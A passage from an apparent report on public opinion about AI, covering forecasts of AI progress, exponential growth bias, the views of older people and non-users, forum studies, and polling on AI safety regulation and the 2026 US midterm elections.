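Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, the estimated task length for a new model was about 12 hours, up from five, though this was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

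Other writers think such tests make AI look better than it is at ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that task lengths extrapolated from test scores, at 80% success, were 33 times longer than those in data on how OpenAI staff use AI, and 41 times longer than those in data from Google. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that the faster progress may not extend to other work. When METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

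People who use a chatbot for recipes and letters see little of the progress that a programmer sees. These users' forecasts of slow progress may fairly reflect their experience but be a poor guide to what AI companies will soon be able to build.

### Straight lines and doublings

Another possible explanation for slow forecasts is exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend a curve as though it were a straight line, or close to one. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so it increases by a larger amount each time. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people rising series of numbers and graphs and asked them to estimate later values. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and steeper growth made the errors worse. Explaining exponential growth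 to participants did not improve their estimates, and people with daily experience of growth processes did no better.

Covid-19 let researchers test whether the bias affects support for policies. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies with Americans in late March 2020. In the first, participants saw the virus's growth as roughly linear. In the other two, participants who were instructed to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more supportive of social distancing than those who weren't. Instruction worked better than it had in 1975, perhaps because the virus was one concrete example that was in the news every day.

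No equivalent experiment on AI has turned up, nor has one that tells some people, chosen at random, that AI will arrive soon and others that it will arrive later, then measures their concern or their support for regulation. The closest evidence is a trend in an American survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). Between 2021 and 2023, respondents came to expect sentient AI sooner, felt more threatened by AI and became more likely to support bans on sentience-related technology. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period and could have caused all three changes, so the trend can't show that expecting sentient AI sooner made people want bans.

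METR's measurements show how far off people could be if they applied this bias to AI. METR scores a model by its "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes. The best horizon was about 1 hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours and doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

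Suppose two people use these figures to predict the horizon in November 2027. One extends a straight line. The horizon gained 26 hours in 20 months, or 1.3 hours a month, which gives

27 + (12 × 1.3) ≈ 43 hours.

The other assumes that the doubling continues:

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours.

The first answer is about one week of work for a human, and the second is nearly seven working weeks. Which answer people have in mind might affect whether they think a safety law can wait a year.

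This calculation is only illustrative, because METR used different sets of tasks for the two measurements. It is also sensitive to the growth rate. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, and at that rate the second answer would be about 195 hours.

Understanding exponential growth would not have been enough to predict AI progress over the last 20 months, because the growth rate itself rose. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original trend from 2019 to 2025 was a doubling of the time horizon about every seven months. Anyone who had applied that rate correctly in March 2025 would have expected a time horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026.

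A model with ten times the time horizon is also not necessarily ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Exponential growth bias may not explain ordinary people's forecasts at all. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants saw numbers and extrapolated them badly, but most people have never seen a chart of AI time horizons and have only impressions from chatbots, the news and work. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a library may expect just a bigger library next year, which would produce a slow forecast without any mistake in arithmetic. LEAP's public panel expected even slower progress than a straight line implies, so its members probably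 had some other reason too, such as a belief that AI would soon hit a limit.

### What "too fast" expresses

People who say AI is advancing "too fast" don't seem to be mainly making a forecast. The American public expects slower progress than experts do, yet nearly two-thirds of it objects to the speed. Pew did not ask its respondents for dates, so its survey can't be used to test directly whether those who expect the quickest progress say "too fast" most often. Expecting rapid change also doesn't always make people uneasy. In a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, reported by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Respondents in those countries were more often excited about AI than nervous.

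They also trusted their governments to regulate AI responsibly, with shares ranging from 70% in Thailand to 81% in Singapore. In the United States 31% did, the lowest share of any country in the survey. This fits the idea that people say AI is advancing too fast when they think nobody is in control of it. In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. But Southeast Asia differs from the United States in many other ways, including how its economies have grown and how readily people give pollsters positive answers.

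Differences between the parties may provide a better test of whether people object to AI's speed because they feel nobody is in control. Gottfried and colleagues found that since 2024, the share of Democrats who lack confidence in the government's regulation of AI has risen by 20 percentage points, to 74%, while the share of Republicans has fallen from 70% to 61%. If that feeling is the cause, objections to AI's speed should also have risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. Pew has asked about speed only once, so nobody can yet tell from its surveys whether they did.

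An experiment would be a better test of why people say AI is advancing too quickly. Researchers could tell one random group that human-level AI is decades away, tell a second that an independent regulator can halt any unsafe system, and tell a third nothing, then ask all three whether AI is advancing too quickly. If people object because they expect human-level AI soon, hearing the later date should reduce their objection. If they are worried about control, hearing about the regulator should reduce it more, even though that group was told nothing about dates. Polls could also ask what people think AI is advancing too quickly for. The Future of Life Institute came closer to this when it asked what people want done about expert-level and superhuman AI, which a later section covers.

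Campaigners who hope to win support by convincing people that powerful AI is close are assuming that the first explanation is correct. If the second is correct, many voters already want AI to slow down even though they don't expect anything dramatic soon, so convincing them of a shorter timeline may add little support. A politician could also satisfy some of those voters by setting up a visible regulator, whether or not it slowed AI down.

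## Older people and people who rarely use AI

Older Americans use AI less than younger ones and have heard less about it, but they are less pessimistic about it than people under 30 and about as likely to want more regulation. This contradicts the common stereotype that older voters fear AI because they have never used it and don't understand it. Non-users are more pessimistic about AI than older people are, and most non-users are not old.

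### One panel, two interviews

The best evidence on this is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which reports two surveys of a probability-based panel of American adults. The center surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, researchers can check whether individuals changed their minds.

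In the summer survey, 30% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Yet 70% of the older group and 74% of the younger group said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The table gives the summer figures, with the spring figures in brackets. Light users had used AI at most a few times in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

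| Group | Expect a negative effect on the US | Say government has done too little to regulate AI | Oppose new data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39% (42%) | 68% (65%) | 61% (49%) |
| 18–29 | 47% (53%) | 74% (70%) | 70% (58%) |
| 30–49 | 42% (47%) | 64% (57%) | 60% (52%) |
| 50–64 | 40% (36%) | 67% (65%) | 58% (45%) |
| 65 and over | 30% (32%) | 70% (73%) | 57% (41%) |
| Democrats | 41% (45%) | 80% (77%) | 69% (57%) |
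| Independents | 46% (42%) | 61% (61%) | 53% (51%) |
| Republicans | 36% (38%) | 58% (53%) | 54% (39%) |
| Non-users in the past month | 54% (46%) | 71% (67%) | 64% (53%) |
| Light users | 40% (47%) | 70% (70%) | 60% (48%) |
| Heavy users | 29% (34%) | 63% (60%) | 60% (48%) |

The summer sample included only 289 people aged 65 or over and 213 under 30, so the 17-point gap in outlook between the two groups has a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap was 21 points in the spring, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the 4-point gap on regulation could easily be.

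Pessimists are more likely to want regulation. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that in the spring, 83% of people who expected AI's effect to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Yet older people were no less keen on regulation than the young, despite their milder outlook. They may expect the government to supervise a powerful industry whatever they think it will do to the country. Party matters much more than age here, with a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

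Older people were less pessimistic on most specific topics too. Half of them expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 69% of adults under 30, and 29% expected it to be bad for education, compared with 51%. The gap was narrower on privacy, where 64% of the oldest group and 72% of the youngest expected harm. Older people were also more often unsure. On the environment, 23% of them gave no opinion, compared with 5% of the youngest adults, and this accounts for some of the difference in how many expected harm there.

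Individuals' answers about AI's effect on the country were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between spring and summer. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Some of the change was probably noise, since the correlation for how much people had heard about AI was only 0.56. The center does not break these correlations down by age, so they don't show whether older people are more set in their views.

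The only large shift was in opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Opposition to new ones nearby rose by 12 points overall, and by about the same amount among people who took part both times, so the rise can't be due to a change in who answered. Among people 65 and over, opposition rose from 41% to 57% and support fell from 33% to 17%, while their view of AI's effect on the country hardly moved. Older people evidently can change their minds within four months, at least about something a company might build nearby. Data centres were also in the news. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) notes that by August protesters were rallying against them in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

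### Most older people use AI, and most non-users are younger

In the summer, 34% of people aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past month, compared with 21% of all adults. So two-thirds of older people had used it. They made up about 22% of the sample, which gives their share of all non-users as roughly

0.22 × 0.34 / 0.21 ≈ 0.36.

Nearly two-thirds of non-users are under 65, and polling them to learn what pensioners think would be very misleading. In the summer, 54% of non-users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of older people. In the spring, only 31% of non-users thought AI would be good for medical research, compared with 63% of people 65 and over. The two groups agree that the government has done too little, but 13% of non-users said it had done too much, about twice the share among older people.

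The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the link between using AI and having a less negative outlook remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When the center considered hearing about AI and using it together, only using it predicted a less negative outlook.

The main divide may be between heavy users and everyone else, though, and trying a chatbot once or twice may do little to change anyone's outlook. In Annenberg's spring survey, light users were as pessimistic as non-users, and only heavy users were less pessimistic. The research organisation NORC found the same pattern in November 2025, when it asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better or worse over 20 years. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 65% of people who never used AI in their personal lives said worse, as did 63% of occasional users, 47% of weekly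 users and 31% of daily users.

The number of non-users also depends on how the question is worded. Annenberg asked whether people had used "or interacted with" AI, which could include a voice assistant or the summary above a list of search results. Pew asked only about chatbots and found far fewer users aged 65 and over. Many older people who told Annenberg that they used AI were probably thinking of something other than a chatbot. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of people 65 and over who said they didn't use AI rose from 25% to 34%, although the technology is spreading. The rise may be chance, or people may have changed their minds about what counts as AI.

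Non-users have different reasons for not using AI. An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), found that 40.5% of its 373 non-users either had not heard of chatbots or did not know how to use them. The other 59.5% preferred not to use them or saw no point. In the first group, 70% said help understanding and using chatbots might lead them to start. Such help would probably persuade fewer people in the second group, about a third of whom had no interest in ever using a chatbot.

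### Age, generation or exposure

At least three things could explain why older and younger people see AI differently. One is age itself, or the stage of life that comes with it. Retired people have no job to lose to AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 8% of people 65 and over worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. If stage of life is the reason, today's anxious 25-year-olds should feel calmer about AI once they retire.

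Another possible reason is generation, meaning the period in which someone grew up. *Technology Caregiving* (2026) points out that older people did not grow up with smartphones or chatbots, which became common only late in their lives. If generation is the reason, young people will keep their present views as they grow old.

The third possible explanation, exposure to AI, can't account for why older people are less pessimistic. Heavy users are the most optimistic group and older people use AI least, so if exposure were the main cause, older people would be the most pessimistic age group. It also isn't clear that using AI makes people more optimistic. People who dislike AI may avoid it, and the many Italians who chose not to use chatbots suggest that some do.

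Age and generation are hard to separate because

age = year of survey − year of birth,

so in any single survey, everyone of the same age also belongs to the same generation. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, tried to compare them. The researchers, most of them at Google, showed 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77 an imitation chatbot that answered 20 ready-made questions on subjects such as cooking and medication. They then checked whether people's ratings of the chatbot fitted better with their exact age or with their generation. Generation did slightly better for how trustworthy and how human-like the system seemed overall, with Generation Z, then 18 to 26, giving the lowest ratings on both. Exact age did better on a single scale from "machine-like" to "human-like", where older people chose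 more human-like ratings, though this result was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

This comparison tests whether opinion changes abruptly at certain ages or gradually with age. An abrupt change at 26 could reflect a difference between generations, but it could equally reflect finishing college or starting a first proper job. All the participants had used voice technology before, so the study provides no evidence about people who hadn't.

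Repeated polls suggest that neither age nor generation is the main cause of the gap between younger and older adults' views of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports annual surveys conducted with Bentley University. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026, the figures were 47% and 39%. Since people under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, the share among everyone else must have fallen from roughly 42% to 37%. Young adults therefore went from being less negative than older adults to being more negative in three years. People's birth years are fixed, and growing three years older could hardly have caused this reversal.

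Something must have happened between 2023 and 2026 that affected young adults more than others, and worry about work is one possible explanation. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who thought it would create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20%, and 41% now have no trust at all. People aged 45 to 59 also became more worried about jobs (from 75% to 84%), so the fear isn't limited to people starting out. The age gap reversed within three years and could reverse again, so campaigners shouldn't assume it is permanent.

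### A helper, a scam and something for the grandchildren

Three pictures of AI recur in surveys and interviews with older people. Many see it as a helper. In February 2025, the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed a random sample of 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97. About half had used a voice assistant such as Alexa in the past year, and 80% of those said it helped them live independently and safely at home. *Unpacking Value Tensions in Older Adults' Engagement with Generative AI* (Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira, 2025) reports how 12 Americans with a median age of 64 saw generative AI. Eight used ChatGPT or something similar for small jobs such as editing text, or "for the little things", as one put it. Even the frequent users did not trust it blindly, and one participant asked, "who's giving you those answers?"

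Older people seem more interested in practical help from AI than in emotional support. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) found that 74% of Americans aged 50 and over were interested in AI for translation and 71% in AI that monitors safety at home or in public, but only 38% in AI for emotional support. One woman in the survey hoped for "a lovely little AI robot" to keep her company and watch over her health. AARP, a membership organisation that lobbies for older Americans, also works with companies that sell technology to them, so it stands to gain from showing both their worries and their interest as customers.

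Others think of AI mainly as a way to cheat them. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. The participants discussed scams in which a caller uses AI to imitate a relative's voice, often a grandchild's, and urgently asks for money. Some couldn't believe they would fall for it, while others were frightened, especially those who had been scammed before.

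Participants had practical defences against scams. When a caller claimed to be one woman's grandson, she said she had three and asked which one he was, and he hung up. Some families had agreed on a code word. Several participants never answered calls from unknown numbers, on the advice of younger relatives, but this made them miss urgent medical messages. The researchers had set scams as a topic, so the discussions can't show how often older people think of them unprompted. But these participants understood the threat well and looked first to their families for protection.

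The third picture is of AI as something for younger people. *Older Adults & AI* (Jordan and Aras, 2025) reports that some participants in four online AARP focus groups thought AI was of little use to them compared with their children or grandchildren. Nobody in these groups was over 65, and two groups consisted of people in their forties, so even middle-aged people can think of AI as belonging to the next generation. Some older people also worry on behalf of the young. One woman in AARP's survey called AI scary and was concerned about what it would do to "our youth and our future".

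These pictures overlap, and the term used for AI can change which one people have in mind. Most of Jordan and Aras's participants did not distinguish AI from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. But *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) reports on focus groups with older people who had just tried a chatbot in an AI literacy project. They saw "AI" as a reliable everyday tool and "generative AI" as more human-like and intellectually powerful. Older people who answer a poll about "AI" may therefore be thinking of everyday devices such as doorbell cameras.

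Older people trust AI about as much as younger adults do. In NORC's survey, half of those aged 60 and over had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 55% of adults under 30 and 42% of those aged 30 to 44. Trust varied much more with use. In the Michigan poll, 70% of people over 50 who had used AI trusted its information at least somewhat, compared with 34% of those who hadn't.

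One result in the Michigan poll seems to support the stereotype, since 53% of people over 50 agreed that AI would do more harm than good. But the tendency of some people to agree with survey statements regardless of their content may have inflated that figure, and respondents could not say that the harm and the good would be about equal. When Gallup offered that answer, 52% of all adults chose it.

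### What they ask of government

The most popular request in these studies is to be told what is AI and what isn't. In the Michigan poll, 92% of people over 50 wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI. More of them wanted to learn more about AI's risks (81%) than about its benefits (58%). The poll had no question about whether the law should require labels, and companies could also meet these wishes voluntarily.

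Some people ask for rules more directly. In AARP's survey, 73% agreed that AI was advancing faster than ethical policies could keep up, though people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated that figure too. One man wanted "specific regulations" on how companies use AI, who oversees the data and how they share private information. In *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a British study of older people, some with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, one survey respondent called regulation inadequate. Another, who had stopped using AI or disliked it, wanted "better monitoring of these tools by independent third parties". A participant in Jordan and Aras's focus groups said, "Nobody's standing up for us."

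These requests mostly concern privacy, fraud and accuracy. Hardly anyone in these studies asked for tests of the most powerful systems or for limits on building them. But the researchers asked mainly about health, safety at home and scams, so the studies don't show that older people would oppose such measures. A law on AI fraud would address a worry this group already expresses. To win their active support for a law on testing advanced AI, a politician would probably first have to explain what the tests were for.

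### What forums can and cannot show

Online forums show what people say about AI when no researcher is asking, but people choose whether to post, and researchers choose where to look. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, reviewed about 90 Reddit communities and kept 39 devoted to AI and related technology. From nearly two million posts, they selected about 230,000 containing words connected with generative AI. Crowd workers labelled a sample of posts as trusting or distrusting, and software labelled the rest.

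Trust slightly outweighed distrust in the posts, even though polls find that most Americans doubt what AI tells them. The most likely reason is that people who join a community about ChatGPT tend to use it. The posts were also mostly about whether the product works. One of the researchers' examples of distrust is a user complaining that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions, which is closer to a customer complaint than to a view on whether anyone should regulate AI.

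Another study of Reddit, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), warns that such communities probably contain more early adopters and technically minded people than the general public does, and that AI may have written some of the posts. YouTube comments may instead overstate viewers' alarm. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that videos on controversial subjects, such as AI art and unregulated technology, drew the most comments. The platform and topic also matter. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) found that TikTok and Reddit posts about AI and health often dealt with companionship and mental health, with little attention to risks.

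The software that sorts posts also makes mistakes. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used a program to find posts about AI's social impact on Chinese social media. The program selected 203,657 of about 595,000 posts, but in a test only 71% of the posts it selected were on the subject. Of the posts about long-term and existential risk, 62% were negative, while those about regulation were mostly neutral or informational. People who post about existential risk are likely to be worried about it already, so the 62% figure is not an estimate of the share of Chinese people who are worried.

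These studies can't show what older people think, because the posters' ages are unknown. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024) found unlabelled AI images with up to 1.4 million likes, comments and shares, and many users who did not seem to realise that the images were synthetic. It did not establish those users' ages, so it does not confirm the popular belief that older users are the ones fooled. Cohn and colleagues cite a study of German speakers aged 18 to 64 in which older participants were worse at spotting AI-generated audio, but no worse with images or text.

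Gransnet, a British forum for grandparents, comes closer to the right age group, though nobody checks its members' ages. People who open a thread about AI are also more interested in the subject than most, so a single thread can only illustrate some members' views. In June 2025, Caleo (2025) started a thread titled *AI*, which ran to 62 posts, by asking whether it was unreasonable to doubt that other members would be interested in the dangers. Caleo later guessed that most elderly people would refuse to learn how to use AI safely. One member used AI for grant applications and thought it brilliant, another didn't trust it and would stick to "old fashioned ways", and a third was certain that it would end the world. Another, Oreo, wrote that AI was here to stay and that "What it does need is regulation."

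Several members posted in more than one thread, and their posts show that people can hold incompatible ideas about AI. One of them, Daddima, evidently knew a famous argument about AI catastrophe but still thought of a chatbot as a reliable reference source. In a June 2025 thread, also titled *AI* (2025), Daddima recommended reading about the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to do so. Seven months later, another member described a chatbot that had invented research papers. This worried Daddima, who wrote, "Surely the point of AI is that it is entirely factual" (MrsSharples, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence replacing people*). Daddima then asked an AI and posted its answer, which was that such systems predict what a plausible reference would look like.

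Another member's posts show how much one person's picture of AI can change in under three years. In November 2023, Whitewavemark2 (2023) admitted to knowing "absolutely nothing" about AI and asked for an explanation in simple language. By August 2025, the same member was using AI to plan weekly menus for 80-year-olds at 1,400 calories a day, with a different country's cooking each week (*What do you use AI for?*, 2025). In June 2026, Whitewavemark2 started the thread *AI, Trump and GN* (2026), writing that chatbots were improving almost daily and might do everything a human can, apart from physical work, within a year or so. By then, the member was worried that the United States could withhold the technology from Europe. This enthusiastic poster is far from typical, but the posts show someone who learned about AI by using it and became more concerned about who controls it.

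## How firm public demand for AI safety rules is

In the autumn of 2026, between 66% and 86% of Americans backed stricter rules for AI, depending on how pollsters asked the question. These majorities included most Republicans and most people who use AI often. But respondents can support a rule in a poll without giving anything up for it, then vote based on other issues.

### What people say they want

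In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development, while 9% opposed it. The poll also offered four options for what American companies should do about the pace of development. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and stopping work on powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety by 30%. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or had no opinion.

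Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, so the words "even if it slows down AI development" describe a benefit to most people, though they seem to describe a drawback of the standards. A harder question would name a loss respondents care about, such as a two-year delay to a new cancer drug.

People who support safety standards may also have different dangers in mind. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many supporters may therefore be thinking more about keeping AI away from criminals than about whether anyone can shut a system down. Quinnipiac ran the poll after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised all these figures.

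Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a lower figure for a vaguer question. Navigator, which polls for progressive campaigners, found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love AI. When respondents were asked to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency.

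### Adding an alternative

Pollsters can test how firm support for a rule is by making people choose between it and something else. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the most detailed attempt, a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it had an interest in finding strong support, but it published the full question wording and results.

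| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

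The proposed ban would last only until research proved the more powerful systems safe. Support for it fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation were evidently rejecting the lack of rules, so a campaigner who quoted only the 63% would greatly overstate support for stopping AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose a halt from a list that also included slowing down. Together, the two results suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans prefer a halt when a milder option is available.

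The institute says its questions pair each option with the strongest objection to it, but that description is generous for the first row of the table. The standards in that question would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. The alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and few industry lobbyists would describe their own position that way. The choice between required and voluntary review is fairer because an AI company might really propose voluntary review, so the 65% who chose required review are probably a better guide to public demand than the 78% in the first row.

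The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest (59%) for having the government test the most capable models for national-security risks, and highest (78%) for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Wording can move support by 19 points, but a majority favored oversight in all eight versions. The survey's best-known result, that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, comes from an agree-or-disagree question, which can overstate support because some people agree with almost any statement.

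The institute's headings can also be misleading. Above one chart, it writes that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but the same document reports Republican support of 61% for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating with allies.

The survey's age results also conflict with those from better samples. It found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35, whereas Annenberg and Gallup found younger people more pessimistic. The questions differ, and an older person may feel little excitement about AI without expecting it to damage the country. But the institute used an opt-in panel with small age groups, so its age results deserve less weight than the majorities it found among voters overall.

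Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the two goals that opponents of regulation most often invoke. However, people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

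### Choosing between packages

A conjoint experiment does force such sacrifices. Participants choose between two policy packages, each made up of several features. Someone who wants both safety and government control may have to choose between a package that offers safety but not government control and one that offers the reverse. Researchers combine the features at random, so they can average over thousands of choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a package's appeal.

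Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the eight possible packages specified whether regulation put safety or innovation first, whether it was national or international, and whether governments or technology companies were in charge. Participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and compared packages for each area.

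Safety had the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a package that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The gaps for government over company control and for international over national regulation were about a quarter of that size.

A gap of 12 points sounds modest beside the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll, but the two figures measure different things. One package in each pair has to win, so the averages for safety and innovation must lie on either side of 50%, at about 56% and 44%. If the features varied independently, half of the pairs would have had the same objective on both sides. In those pairs, the objective could not affect the choice, and each package won half the time on average. Let *w* be the share of choices that safety won when it actually faced innovation. Then

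0.56 = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × *w*), so *w* = 0.62.

People therefore chose safety in about 62% of direct contests, even though the other two features also influenced their choices. By the same calculation, they chose government control over company control about 53% of the time. That preference is much weaker than American polls suggest, and it varied widely between countries. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government control, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards company control.

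Safety came out ahead in all seven countries, most clearly in the UK, Germany and the US. The preference was modest in India and small enough in China to be due to chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation. The preference for safety hardly varied between the workplace, policing and war, and did not depend on whether people were on the left or right.

Participants also rated each package on a seven-point scale, and even packages with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. They seem to prefer almost any regulation to none, as American voters did in the AI Policy Institute's survey. The experiment's weakness is that "innovation" is abstract. Someone who was willing to give it up in December might object if a rule took away a product they use every day.

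### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Support for AI safety rules is broad, and it holds up against most of the alternatives that researchers have offered. Far fewer people consider AI a top priority, though their share rose quickly in 2026. When Navigator asked Americans to name the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue grew as much. AI is now level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and living costs, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose health care.

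If 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and only 21% put AI among their top five issues, then at least 45% want more regulation but think the government should deal with five other issues first.

The share is far smaller when people can name only one issue. In NBC's poll of October 2026, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters days before the election and also found 3%, which placed data centres 14th out of 15 issues. OpenAI, which builds data centres, paid for TrueDot's survey and had reason to welcome a low figure, but NBC had no such interest and found the same share. Both questions concerned data centres, so they may miss voters who worry about AI itself.

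In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Navigator's trend suggests they are right. But voters can expect an issue to matter more to the public without being willing to change their own vote over it.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Surveys differ on how much AI contributed to the result, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, only about a quarter called AI data centres "crucial". Even in NBC's poll, far more people named government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) as crucial or major factors. Voters could call every issue on the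 list important, so the 56% is weak evidence of how many votes AI changed.

An experiment in TrueDot's survey shows how much such figures depend on wording. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some". Asking "how much" implies that there was some influence, and many people go along with the suggestion. The exit polls' figures may be inflated in the same way.

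Party loyalty also limited the effect. CBS's exit poll found that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents voted for Democrats, but the Republicans among them still mostly voted Republican. Their opposition did not decide their vote, even though data centres were in the news.

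Candidates thought data centres were worth raising. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after running advertisements that called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, whom she nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, where Gina Hinojosa won the governorship, Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) counts data centres among the themes of Democratic campaigns all the way down the ballot.

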